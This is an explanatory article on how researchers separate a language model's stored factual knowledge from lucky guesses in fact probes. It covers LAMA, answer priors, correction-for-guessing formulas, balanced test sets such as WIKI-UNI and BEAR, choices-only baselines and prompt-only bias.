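# Controls that separate knowing a fact from guessing it in language models

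## What a fact probe measures and how a guess can pass it

A fact probe tests a language model on one fact by scoring its answer against a reference. Researchers use these probes to estimate how much a model has learned about the world from its training text, as distinct from what it can look up or read in the question. A correct answer does not show that the model learned the fact, because the question often contains enough information to guess it.

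*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) illustrates the problem with a quiz. A quizmaster asks a person who claims to know a lot of facts for the native language of the actor Jean Marais, and the person correctly answers French. The quizmaster is impressed, but then realizes that Jean is a typical French name. The next question is about Daniel Ceccaldi, who also acted in French films but has an Italian-sounding surname, and the person wrongly answers Italian. They score a respectable 50%, yet they may have known neither answer. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, gave the same two answers.

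### From a triple to a score

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA (Language Model Analysis), a benchmark whose design most later work copied or reacted against. Each of its facts about a named person, place or thing is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). The researchers wrote one sentence template by hand for each relation, then filled in the subject and left the object blank, as in "Dante was born in ____." BERT suits this format because its training consisted largely of filling in hidden words. The model assigns a probability to each of about 21,000 candidate words, the same list for every model compared, and the word with the highest probability counts as its answer. Petroni and colleagues say a model knows a fact if it fills the blank correctly.

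The largest part of LAMA comes from Wikidata, the public database of facts that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. It has 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each, 34,039 in all. Smaller parts cover birth and death facts from Wikipedia, common-sense statements, and 305 questions that the experimenters rewrote as sentences with a blank. The usual score is accuracy, which papers also label P@1 or Hits@1:

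accuracy = (1/|R|) Σ_r (1/|D_r|) Σ_(s,o) 1[ô = o]

Here R is the set of relations, D_r the set of subject–object pairs for relation r, and ô the model's top-ranked word; the bracket is 1 when that word matches the reference object o and 0 otherwise. Averaging within each relation first gives every relation the same weight, however many facts it has. On the Wikidata part, BERT-large, the larger of two versions, scored 32.3%. Its score ranged from 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as *capital of* to 24.3% on relations in which a subject can have several correct objects.

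Current models can be tested with direct questions instead of blanks to fill in. The experimenter asks a short question and tells the model to keep the answer short. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), for example, requests "a single entity, as concise as possible". *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) puts 1,000 such questions to models without search tools, for instance which university gave David Hibbett a Bachelor of Arts degree. A second language model then grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) asks for a name, a number or a specific term because a model can guess a yes or a no. This lowers the guess rate, meaning the accuracy to expect from a model that lacks the facts under test, but a model can still guess a short, specific term, as the person in the quiz did with "French".

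### The inference behind the score

Reading a correct answer as evidence of a stored fact takes three steps:

1. The model answers the question correctly.
2. A model without the fact would probably have answered it wrongly.
3. So the model has stored the fact.

The experimenter observes the correct answer directly but must estimate the guess rate, which is how often a model that hadn't stored the fact would still answer correctly. How strongly a correct answer indicates storage depends largely on this rate. Suppose a model that has stored a fact answers correctly 90% of the time, and before the test the experimenter sees a 50% chance that the model has stored it. If the guess rate is 1%, a correct answer raises that probability to about 99%. If the guess rate is 60%, the same answer raises it only to 60%.

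Experimenters have no model without the fact to test. They have one trained network, and they do not know which facts it lacks, since that is what they are trying to find out. They therefore need a stand-in for such a model, and the literature contains at least eight.

| Stand-in for "a model without the fact" | Source of guesses that it exposes |
|---|---|
| A rule that always gives the relation's commonest answer | A lopsided distribution of correct answers |
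| The same model, with the subject hidden from the question | Wording that favours one answer |
| A model with only the spelling or style of the name to go on | Name cues |
| An untrained network of the same design, with a prompt tuned on other facts | Regularities in the facts used for tuning |
| A small classifier trained on random labels | The classifier's own capacity to learn |
| The same model, with only what the solved examples in the prompt reveal | Examples that give away the range of answers |
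| The same model, with an invented or matched name in the question | Anything that does not depend on this particular subject |
| A model whose training data lacked the fact or contained a different one | Anything that does not depend on having read the fact |

The details vary even within one row. For example, *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) pairs each well-known figure with up to four control names, one of which keeps the first name and changes the surname.

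The choice of stand-in for a guessing model can change whether a correct answer counts as evidence of knowledge. Suppose a model correctly answers that Ceccaldi's native language is French. A model guessing from the name alone would have answered Italian, so by that standard the correct answer is good evidence of a stored fact. But French is the right answer to more than half of LAMA's native-language questions, and a rule that always answers French would also get Ceccaldi right, without any information about any actor. The question about Marais can't separate knowing from guessing, since both stand-ins answer French.

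### Recall, inference, heuristic and guess

A model can reach a correct answer in at least four ways, which differ in how much information about the particular subject they use. Recall uses information about the subject, stored in training, that already contains the answer. Inference also uses stored information about the subject, but the model has to work out the answer from other facts. A heuristic is a general rule that applies to the subject only as a member of some class, such as people with Italian names. A blind guess uses only the type of answer that the question calls for. Classifying a single answer is harder than defining these four types, as some of the randomly picked BERT-large outputs in Petroni and colleagues' paper show.

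In one fact probe, the model completes "iPod Touch is produced by ____." BERT-large ranked Apple first with a probability of about 20%, but it gave Nokia about 18%, with Sony not far behind. The product's name doesn't reveal the company, so the model may have ranked Apple first because it had weakly stored the fact. But a model that had learned only that the iPod Touch is a consumer electronics product could produce the same pattern.

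A model can pass a fact probe by inferring the answer instead of recalling it. One question in the benchmark by Haas and colleagues is about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, which is 30 years. A model may have read the age gap somewhere, or it may have stored the two birth dates and subtracted. Either way it has stored relevant information, but in the second case the stored facts are the birth dates, not the age gap. To reduce this confusion, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, test for stored facts only with the model's "thinking" (the intermediate text it writes before answering) switched off, which gives it less room to derive an answer.

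*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where recall is hard to tell apart from a heuristic. A model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". It may have stored the children's author's birthplace, or it may be guessing from her Swedish-sounding name. Lindgren is famous enough that recall is likely, but the model could also get the answer right from her name alone.

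A model's probabilities can help show that it is guessing. When BERT-large was asked for the playing position of the footballer Patrick Oboya, it spread its probability over "centre", "center", "midfielder", "forward" and "midfield", giving none of them more than about 14%. The reference answer, "midfielder", came third. A small change of wording could have put it first, and the probe would then have counted the fact as known. Someone who saw only the top-ranked word could not tell that correct answer from the others.

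### Whether a lucky answer counts as knowledge

Philosophers have long held that being right by luck is not knowing. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) try to apply five definitions of knowledge from epistemology to language models. Several exclude lucky guesses, for different reasons. Crispin Sartwell defines knowledge as true belief but denies that a guess is a belief, because a belief has to fit into a system of related beliefs. On the account that Fierro and colleagues take from Robert Nozick, a guess is not knowledge because it lacks justification. Linda Zagzebski requires the believer to reach the truth because of an intellectually virtuous act, not by accident.

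The quiz most closely resembles one of Edmund Gettier's cases. John sees what he takes for a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep stands out of sight behind it. John's belief is true and he has a reason for it, but the reason has nothing to do with the sheep that makes it true. A model that outputs "French" because of the name Jean is in a slightly better position than John, since people with French names tend to speak French, but it still has no information about Marais.

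By these standards LAMA's definition of knowing is loose. Fierro and colleagues place it nearest to plain true belief, without the requirement that a model's beliefs be consistent. In their survey of 105 respondents, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, 52% of the computer scientists agreed with that definition and 49% of the philosophers disagreed. A definition that requires intellectual virtue had more support, from 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists. Some of the definitions also require much more than storing a fact. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. Under the strict reading of true belief, this contradiction means the model does not know that platypuses are mammals, although it plainly has the fact in some form. Controls for guessing test only whether a fact is stored,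 so a model could pass all of them and still fail Sartwell's test.

Guessing from names can also be useful, because names carry real information. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, gave models the full names and home counties of American voters and asked for each voter's race. The best of the main models classified 83.8% of a balanced Florida sample correctly, against 78.0% for the standard method, which combines census tables of names with local demographics. Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, found that language models also predicted nationality better than classifiers trained for the task, and that when they got the country wrong they tended to get the region right. The accuracy of such guesses is limited, since a name like Lee is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries.

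Dasanaike had the opposite concern. If the voter files were in the training data, a model might simply remember a voter's race, and the result would reveal little about its skill with names. So Dasanaike checked that the advantage held on the Alabama and South Carolina files, which are never posted publicly, and that accuracy held up on synthetic names. That study was meant to measure heuristic inference, and recall would have distorted the result. Neither is a defect in itself, but a fact probe's score mixes the two. This matters to anyone who asks about an individual, because a model using a rule that is right about most people with Italian-sounding names will be wrong about Ceccaldi and sound just as sure.

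### Accuracy as a lower bound

Petroni and colleagues concluded that LAMA measures a lower bound on what a model knows, because some templates work better than others and a model may fail a question whose answer it has stored. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) made the same argument in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, calling existing results "simply a *lower bound*". For example, given "DirectX is developed by ____", BERT ranked Intel first, but when the prompt instead said that ____ released DirectX, it correctly ranked Microsoft first. By searching for better prompts, they raised the smaller BERT's accuracy on LAMA's Wikidata part from 31.1% to 34.1% with one prompt per relation, and to 39.6% with a weighted combination of several. They interpreted the gain as a tighter lower bound on what the model knows.

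Later work supports the claim that probes miss facts a model knows. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) reports that models know more than even the best template brings out. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, first on Wikipedia passages cut off just before the answer and then on questions about the same facts. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 completed 95–98% of the facts in their original context but, without thinking, could not recall 25–33% of them when asked in other ways.

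Accuracy is still not a lower bound on the share of facts a model has stored, because lucky guesses can raise the score. Suppose a model has stored 30 of 100 facts, and the template brings out 24 of them. If it guesses on the other 76 questions and is right 5% of the time, it gains about 4 correct answers and scores 28%, below the 30% it has stored. If its guesses are right 20% of the time, it gains about 15 and scores 39%. Accuracy stays at or below the true share only while lucky guesses do not outnumber the stored facts that the template fails to bring out, and neither number can be read from the score. A better prompt may raise accuracy by bringing out more stored facts or by improving the guesses. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, questioned the lower bound for this reason after finding that prompts tuned on other facts could draw some correct answers even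 from a network with random parameters.

The bound is safer where facts are hard to guess. Calderon and colleagues selected facts that a language model had judged non-guessable from the preceding text, and counted a fact as known only if the tested model correctly answered four questions about it, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object. Fewer than 0.5% of facts failed the original-context test but passed the four-question test when the model answered without thinking. This is reassuring about their benchmark, but it relies partly on one model's judgement of what another could guess, and the figure excludes guesses from any cue strong enough to help on both tests.

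## Answer priors and the majority-answer baseline

Some facts are easy to guess because most questions about the same relation share one answer. The answer prior, P(o | r), is the share of relation r's facts that have o as their object. In the Wikidata facts that Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) used for *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, French was the answer to 60% of native-language questions, and Antarctica was the answer to 72% of continent questions. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik explain in *BEAR* (2024) that Antarctica is so common because random samples of Wikidata include many obscure islands near it.

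### Three ways to guess without the subject

Consider a model that understands a question but has no information about its subject. It gives the answer o with some probability q(o), which is the same for every subject. Its guess rate, g, is then

g = Σ_o q(o) P(o | r)

The three usual baselines differ only in the choice of q.

Uniform chance gives every candidate word the same probability, so with LAMA's list of about 21,000 words, the guessing rate g is about 0.005%. This is far too low for any model that has learned English, since it would not name a vegetable when asked for someone's native language.

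Chance within the right answer type means guessing uniformly among plausible answers, such as languages. LAMA's relations have 151 possible objects on average (Dufter, Kassner and Schütze, 2021, *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*). For a relation of that size, the probability g of guessing correctly is about 0.7%.

The majority-answer baseline puts all the probability on the relation's most common object, so g equals the largest value of the prior. No other rule that ignores the subject can beat it, because g is a weighted average of the prior's values, which cannot exceed the largest one. A model that guessed in proportion to the prior would do worse. If French is the answer to 60% of questions and ten other languages to 4% each, that model would be right 0.6² + 10 × 0.04² = 37.6% of the time.

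On the Wikidata part of LAMA, always giving the majority answer scores 22.0%, while BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, scored 31.1% with the hand-written templates. The 22.0% baseline uses the most common answer in the test set itself. Choosing the majority answer from other Wikidata facts instead gives 17.3%. A later section explains how prompts trained on such facts can exploit them.

The majority-answer baseline falls to 1.8% on the one-to-one relations, *capital* and *capital of*, where nearly every question has a different answer. BERT-base scored 68.0% on these relations. Guessing without considering the subject cannot explain that result, although it could explain much of the 31.1%.

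Dufter and colleagues found that one object tends to dominate BERT's answers for a given relation, and that this is often the most common correct answer, although BERT does not strictly follow the majority rule. Of the 151 possible objects, BERT used only 85 on average.

### Correcting a score for guessing

A formula from educational testing turns accuracy and a guess rate into an estimate of how many facts a model has stored. Let k be the share of facts stored and a the accuracy. Suppose the model answers every stored fact correctly and guesses the rest, with a success rate of g. Then

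a = k + (1 − k)g

and solving for k gives

k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose a model scores 70% on a relation whose majority answer is correct 60% of the time. Then k, the fraction of facts it has stored, is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. In a test of 100 questions, the model has stored 25 facts and guesses 45 of the other 75 correctly. If the relation instead has 40 equally common answers, the chance of a correct guess, g, is 0.025, and k = 0.675 / 0.975, or about 0.69. A score of 70% can therefore mean that a model has stored a quarter of the facts or more than two thirds of them.

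Teachers know another form of this formula as the correction for guessing. In a test with n options per question, R right answers and W wrong ones, the corrected score is R − W/(n − 1), which equals k times the number of questions when g = 1/n and no question is left blank. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, describes the accompanying instructions, which tell students to leave a question blank if they would be guessing among all the options, but to guess if they can rule some out. A blind guess gains nothing on average under this scoring, because the penalties for wrong guesses cancel the points from lucky ones.

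The derivation assumes that the model answers correctly on every fact it has stored, but templates fail to retrieve some of them. If the model answers stored facts correctly only 90% of the time, the denominator becomes 0.9 − g, and the first example gives 33% instead of 25%. The derivation also assumes that the model guesses correctly at the same rate on every fact it lacks, and that g is the rate for those facts, not just for the test as a whole. The Educational Testing Service's *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* lists ways in which human test-takers violate these conditions: they have partial knowledge, eliminate options, favour certain positions on the page and differ in their willingness to guess.

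Applied to the scores that Zhong and colleagues report, the correction gives very different results for different kinds of relation:

| LAMA questions | Majority answer | BERT-base | Estimated share stored, k |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, such as *capital of* | 1.8% | 68.0% | 67.4% |
| Many-to-one, such as *place of birth* | 23.9% | 32.4% | 11.2% |
| Many-to-many, such as *shares border with* | 22.0% | 24.7% | 3.5% |
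| All | 22.0% | 31.1% | 11.7% |
| All, without questions that a name gives away | 23.8% | 21.8% | −2.6% |

The share of stored facts in the last row is negative, which is impossible. This happened because BERT-base scored below the majority-answer baseline after Poerner and colleagues removed the questions with helpful names. A model that does not know the most common answer, or does not always give it, guesses worse than the baseline, so subtracting the whole baseline removes some correct answers that came from stored facts. A score well above the baseline is therefore hard to explain by the prior, but a score below it does not show that the model has stored nothing.

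Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, applied the same correction with chance as the guess rate. They took facts linking drugs to diseases from the medical database PrimeKG and had a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, choose between the true disease and four random diseases from the same relation. For facts that the drug's Wikipedia article did not mention, the model picked the true disease 25.1% of the time. With g = 0.20, k = 0.051 / 0.80, or about 6.4%, so they concluded that the model knew only about 6% of these facts.

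The 6.4% estimate depends on the assumption that a model without the fact would choose evenly among the five diseases. In another experiment in the same paper, Rayeed and colleagues gave a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, lists of closely related diseases and asked which one a drug was linked to. The model was right 35.9% of the time, while a rule that ignored the drug and picked the disease with the most abstracts in PubMed, the medical literature database, was right 46.8% of the time. If a model also favours diseases it has read about often, it would not choose evenly, and some of the 5 points above chance could come from popularity instead of stored facts about drugs.

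### When the correction misleads

A single average guess rate can hide large differences between relations. Suppose a test has two relations of equal size, with majority-answer baselines of 60% and 2%. Model A scores 60% on the first and 40% on the second. Model B scores 90% and 10%. Both models average 50%, so the formula gives k = 28% for both when it uses the average guess rate of 31%. Calculating k for each relation and then averaging gives 19% for model A and 42% for model B. The correction should therefore be applied to each relation before averaging.

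Calculating k separately for each relation does not help if the facts a model has stored differ systematically from those it lacks. Suppose 60 of 100 people are native French speakers, and a model has stored the native language of 30 of the 100 and answers "French" for everyone else. If 18 of those 30 are native French speakers, matching the overall proportion, the model gets all 60 French speakers right and 12 others. It scores 72%, and the formula correctly gives k = 30%. If all 30 are French speakers, the model scores 60% and k is zero, because guessing would have given the same answers. If none of the 30 is a French speaker, the model scores 90% and k is 75%.

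The first error is a particular worry for language models because the most common answers may also be the ones their training text covers best. Dufter and colleagues checked for it by dropping every fact whose answer was the relation's most common object, so that always giving that object would score zero. BERT's accuracy, measured with a restricted list of answers, fell from 39.6% to 35.7%. Most of its score therefore did not depend on the majority answer, although guessing the second or third most common answer could still have helped it.

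### Ranking within one answer type

Because LAMA uses an open list of words, its fact probes test whether a model finds the right kind of answer as well as the right answer. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, BERT-base completed "Snowdon is located in ____" with "Wales". This is correct, but the probe counted it as an error because the reference answer was "Europe".

Dufter and colleagues call the two steps typing and ranking. To test only ranking, they gave the model a list of the objects that occur in the relation and took its highest-scoring word from that list. The same BERT-base model scored 39.6% this way, 8.5 points more than with the open vocabulary. The gain includes both correct answers that the open vocabulary had hidden and correct guesses, which are more likely with a shorter list. The majority-answer baseline scores 22.0% under both methods because it always gives an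 answer of the right type.

They then compared BERT with fastText, a much simpler method that learns one vector for each word or word piece from the text around it. These vectors are called static because they do not change with the sentence. To answer a question, the researchers averaged the vectors of the subject's pieces and chose the candidate whose vector was most similar to that average. The method received no information about the relation, so given "Paris" and a list of countries, it picks the same country whether the question is about capitals or anything else.

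With a vocabulary of one million entries, fastText scored 41.2%, slightly above BERT's 39.6%. Its score fell to 26.9% with BERT's vocabulary and to 16.4% with a 30,000-entry vocabulary of its own. In nine other languages, fastText's static vectors also beat a multilingual version of BERT when their vocabulary was large enough. Multilingual BERT scored below the majority answer in six of the nine. In Arabic, for example, it scored 17.2%, compared with 21.9% for the majority answer and 31.7% for fastText.

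BERT could match fastText without guessing blindly, because static vectors contain information about particular subjects. A name's vector depends on the words that appeared near it in training, but it doesn't record how the name is related to those words. Given the same list of cities, fastText would give the same answer for a person's birthplace and workplace. The comparison shows that associations between names are enough to match BERT's score, and Dufter and colleagues suggest that BERT may work in a similar way. Both systems can get partial credit if knowing that Paris and France go together counts as part of knowing the fact. Testing knowledge of the relation itself requires questions in which the same subject has different answers of the same type.

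The comparison also favours fastText in one respect, because static vectors have no good way to find the right answer type without a list, whereas BERT usually infers it from the sentence. BERT also kept its accuracy on long names that its vocabulary splits into several pieces, while fastText's accuracy dropped.

### Test sets with lower guess rates

Test designers can lower the guess rate instead of correcting for it afterwards, for example by making every answer equally common. WIKI-UNI, which the next section covers, does this for LAMA's relations, and Wiland and colleagues did it in BEAR, a new set of 7,731 facts from 60 relations.

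Most BEAR relations have between 5 and 25 possible answers, each correct for the same number of subjects. For each fact, the experimenters write one sentence per possible answer and pick the one with the highest probability under the model. In their example for Uganda, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" has a log-likelihood of −6.2, compared with −7.1 for the same sentence with Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 with Thimphu and −9.8 with Buenos Aires. The method works for answers of any length, both with models like BERT and with models like GPT that generate text from left to right.

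When a dataset's answers are balanced, always giving the majority answer scores no better than any other guess of the right type. On BEAR, random choice scores 4.7%, and any rule that ignores the subject scores about the same because the answers are nearly balanced. BERT-base scored 18.4%, and Llama-2-13B, the best of 22 models, scored 66.9%. Correcting for guessing with g = 0.047 lowers these scores to 14.4% and 65.3%, so the choice of baseline has little effect.

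Wiland and colleagues favoured well-known subjects, so BEAR measures knowledge of popular things, and they had to discard relations whose answers they could not balance. They also removed subjects whose names overlap with the answer, such as the Apple Watch for a question about its manufacturer. But a model can still infer an answer from the style of a name. Even if a list has equal numbers of French and Italian speakers, the model can guess that a person with a French-sounding name speaks French.

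*KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) widens the range of answers instead of balancing them. LAMA accepts only answers that are a single entry in the models' vocabularies, which favours common words and well-known places. KAMEL has 46,800 questions on 234 relations, and its answers average nearly five vocabulary entries and include small villages, full names and numbers. It also accepts alternative names, such as "USA" for the United States, and allows up to ten correct answers per question.

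Given ten solved examples on each test, OPT-13B had an F1 score of 52.9% on LAMA and 17.6% on KAMEL. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that it gives. On the 40 relations that the two tests share, it scored 52.9% on LAMA and 24.0% on KAMEL. Guess rates alone do not explain this gap, because KAMEL also asks about more obscure subjects and requires longer answers.

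Some KAMEL relations still have skewed answer distributions, and always giving the most common answer scores 9.7%, more than half of OPT-13B's score. OPT-13B scored highest on *animal breed*, at 93.0%, because most of the animals are racehorses and all of those are Thoroughbreds. It scored 91.6% on *continent*, where Antarctica is again a common answer. Averaging these relations with hundreds of harder ones hides the problem.

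FACTS Parametric, the part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (December 2025) that tests models without search tools, excludes yes-or-no answers and keeps only questions that none of five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) answered correctly. This should also remove many predictable answers, since at least one of the five models would probably have made an obvious guess. However, the remaining questions may be ones for which the obvious guess is wrong, so a low guess rate on this test need not carry over to ordinary questions.

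The designers also point out that guessing is the best strategy when accuracy is the score, because a wrong answer scores the same as declining to answer. OpenAI's o3 was more accurate than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%), but it declined only 1.9% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%. On the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 led by 64.3% to 58.2%. This second measure discourages guessing, but it can make a model that answers very few questions look better than it is. GPT-5 mini declined two thirds of the questions and got 49.6% of the rest right, but its overall accuracy was only 16.0%.

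### How the answer type changes the guess rate

A yes-or-no question has a chance rate of 50%, but such questions may contribute little to the score on a whole test. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested six frontier models on every question in a benchmark about document collections, withholding the documents and telling the models to guess if unsure. It estimated that chance alone would answer about 3% of all questions correctly, almost entirely through questions with two possible answers. At a 50% chance rate, that implies that two-answer questions make up about 6% of the test. The models got more than half of these two-answer questions right, so chance was not their only source of correct answers. The 3% estimate suggests that chance adds little to the average score, but it can't show whether a single "yes" was a guess.

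For people, places and numbers, the guess rate depends mainly on how many answers are plausible. OPT-13B's scores on KAMEL follow this pattern, although they are not guess rates. Among relations that ask for a place, it scored 55.1% on the country something belongs to and zero on *shares border with*, where most of the answers are small municipalities. Among relations that ask for a person, it scored 17.5% on a team's head coach and zero on a person's teacher.

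Accuracy on numeric answers varies just as widely. The model scored 37.0% on how many children a person has, for which only a few values are likely, and zero on years of birth and death. It always gave a valid four-digit year of birth, but its answers were off by 59 years on average.

The scoring rule also affects how easily a model can guess such answers. FACTS Parametric accepts any value from 203 to 206 °C as the boiling point of triphosgene, a chemical reagent. A range this narrow adds little to the guess rate, but accepting any birth year within a few decades would make guessing much easier.

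### Multiple choice without the question

The guess rate g on a multiple-choice test can be higher than one divided by the number of options, because the correct option may stand out by being longer, more precise or the odd one out. A choices-only baseline measures this by showing the model the options without the question. If the model still picks the right option more often than chance, its choices-only accuracy is a better estimate of g. For example, if a model scores 80% on a four-option test, the estimated share of questions it knows, k, is 73% when g is 25%, but 60% when g is set to a choices-only accuracy of 50%.

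Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) show in *BenchMarker* that using choices-only accuracy in this way can overcorrect. One of their questions offers styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink container. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three do not break down, and use its knowledge to answer that question. The second route uses the knowledge that the test is meant to measure.

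To separate shortcuts from inferring the question, Balepur and colleagues asked three strong models to answer from the options alone and then write down what they thought the question was. Another model judged whether the inferred question matched the real one. They counted a shortcut only if the three models' majority answer was right and the inferred question was wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, 83% of questions were suspect by choices-only accuracy, but only 6% met this criterion. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, 31% met it. The judge's decisions matched human annotations on 82% of the items in a validation set.

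A model can correctly infer the question without knowing about the topic, though. Balepur and colleagues also found that 47% of the TruthfulQA questions they checked were online with their answers. A model trained on one of those pages could recognise the options and reproduce the question from memory. Its answer would then come from a stored copy of the test item, and not necessarily from the fact that the item asks about.

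## Prompts that favour an answer before a subject is named

The wording of a question can make a model favour one answer even when the question names no subject. Researchers measure this with a prompt-only query, which is the question with its subject hidden. For BERT, they replace the subject with the symbol that marks a hidden word, so "Dante was born in ____" becomes "____ was born in ____". BERT then assigns a probability to each candidate word for the final blank. These probabilities form the prompt-only distribution, q(o | t), where t is the wording and o is an answer.

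The prompt-only distribution is easily confused with the answer prior, which depends only on the test set. The prompt-only distribution comes from one model's response to one wording, so it can change with the wording but does not depend on the test set. For example, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, hid the subject in a LAMA question, "____ is affiliated with the ____ religion", and BERT-base gave "Christian" a probability of about 90%. That probability would be the same even if every subject in the test set were Muslim.

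The guess rate depends on both distributions. The formula from the previous section still applies, but the experimenter now measures q for a real model instead of assuming it. A strong preference raises the score only where the preferred answers are also common in the test set. Xu and colleagues checked how often that happens by giving BERT-base's top prompt-only answer to every question. With LAMA's hand-written prompts, this scored 5.2%, far below the 22.0% majority-answer baseline, so BERT's favoured answer is often not the most common one in the test set.

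BERT-base scored 37.1% on LAMA when it chose from a list of answers of the right type. Correcting for guessing gives about 34% of facts stored if the guess rate g is 5.2%, but 19% if g is 22.0%. The 5.2% rate is probably too low, because a model that lacks a fact is still given the subject's name, which at least shows whether the subject is a football club or a town. The 22.0% rate is probably too high, because the model isn't told which answer is most common in the test.

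The result can also depend on what replaces the subject. Llama 2 generates text from left to right and has no symbol for a hidden word, so Xu and colleagues used "N/A" instead. They also reworded some prompts so that the answer came last. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) replaces the subject with repeated letters, such as x or w, that match its length in tokens. This keeps the rest of the sentence in the same position, although real questions don't have strings of repeated letters as subjects.

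### The same relations with equally common answers

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, kept the wording of the prompts fixed and changed the distribution of correct answers. They built a second test set, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations as LAMA but with every answer to a relation equally common. If BERT were retrieving facts, its answers should change along with the correct ones.

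"Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?" sampled up to 50,000 facts per relation from Wikidata and kept those whose answer was a single word in BERT's vocabulary. For each relation, it counted how many facts had each answer and took the median count. It discarded answers with fewer facts than the median and randomly trimmed the others down to it. If London is the answer to 900 facts, Lyon to 40 and Ghent to 12, the median is 40, so London keeps 40 of its facts, Lyon keeps all 40 and Ghent is dropped. The finished set has about 70,000 facts, twice as many as LAMA.

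BERT-large gave these results with the hand-written prompts, averaged over relations:

| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that the commonest correct answer covers | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| Questions that the five commonest correct answers cover | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Questions that BERT's commonest prediction covers | 31.1% | 27.1% |
| Questions that BERT's five commonest predictions cover | 57.9% | 52.2% |
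| Accuracy | 30.4% | 16.5% |

BERT's predictions stayed almost as concentrated as before, even though the correct answers were now evenly spread. For more than half of the relations, the distributions of its predictions on the two test sets had a correlation above 0.8. RoBERTa-large, a later model of the same kind, behaved similarly, and its accuracy fell from 23.7% to 13.6%.

The table also gives a lower bound on the errors that came from overusing a few answers. Any five answers in WIKI-UNI are together correct for at most 7.8% of the questions, but BERT gave one of its five most frequent answers to 52.2%. At least 44.4% of the questions therefore received one of these answers when it was wrong, which is more than half of BERT's errors.

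BERT scored 16.5% on WIKI-UNI, where no rule that ignores the subject can score above 1.7%, so it must have used some information about the subjects, although part of that could have come from name cues. If the majority answer sets the guess rate, the estimated share of stored facts is higher on WIKI-UNI (15%) than on LAMA (11%). The fall in accuracy therefore does not mean that BERT's correct answers on LAMA were mostly luck.

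WIKI-UNI differs from LAMA in more than its answer prior. LAMA's facts come from a collection that matches Wikidata entries to Wikipedia text, which BERT was trained on. Cao and colleagues sampled Wikidata directly, so some of their facts may not appear in that text, and this alone would lower accuracy. Wiland and colleagues also object that seven of the 41 relations hold more than half of WIKI-UNI's facts. Cao and colleagues averaged over relations, so the large ones do not dominate their figures, but the small relations have fewer questions, so their scores are noisier.

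### Whether BERT makes guided guesses

Cao and colleagues next compared BERT's predictions on WIKI-UNI with the prompt-only distribution. The correlation between the two exceeded 0.6 in more than half of the relations for each of three kinds of prompt. The researchers concluded that BERT mainly makes "guided guesses", drawing answers from the distribution that the prompt's wording sets up, with only moderate influence from the subject.

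A model that has stored many facts could produce the same correlation. Suppose a relation has n equally common answers, and a model has stored a share k of the facts, spread evenly over the answers. For the rest, it draws an answer from its prompt-only distribution. The share of its predictions that name the answer o is then

p(o) = k/n + (1 − k) q(o)

This is a linear function of q(o), so the correlation between p and q is exactly 1 for any k below 100%. With enough questions, a model that has stored 90% of the facts would show the same correlation as one that has stored none. The correlation shows that a model falls back on the wording when it lacks a fact, but not how often this happens.

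Concentration is more informative because it changes with k. Suppose there are 50 possible answers and the model's five favourites take up 60% of its prompt-only distribution. Those five will cover 60% of its predictions when k is 0 but only 15% when k is 90%. BERT's favourites covered 52% of its predictions, so by this measure it seems to guess often.

Neither measure can show whether a single answer was known or guessed. Suppose 17 of 1,000 people were born in London, and a model answers "London" for 270 of the 1,000. If it gave this answer without regard to the person, it would be right for about 5 of the 17. If it is right for 15, most of those correct answers must depend on information about the person, even though the model greatly overuses "London". The overall distribution of predictions would be almost the same in both cases.

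Research on the inner workings of language models also suggests that a prompt's wording still favours certain answers when the model recalls a fact. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examines attention heads, the components that move information between words in a prompt. Some heads respond mainly to the relation and raise the probability of many answers that fit it, such as a range of sports. Others respond mainly to the subject, and the model adds the contributions of both kinds. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) found that the relation begins to affect the model's output in the middle layers, and the particular subject only in the late layers. If recall works this way, a prompt-only query isolates one part of the process by which the model retrieves a stored fact.

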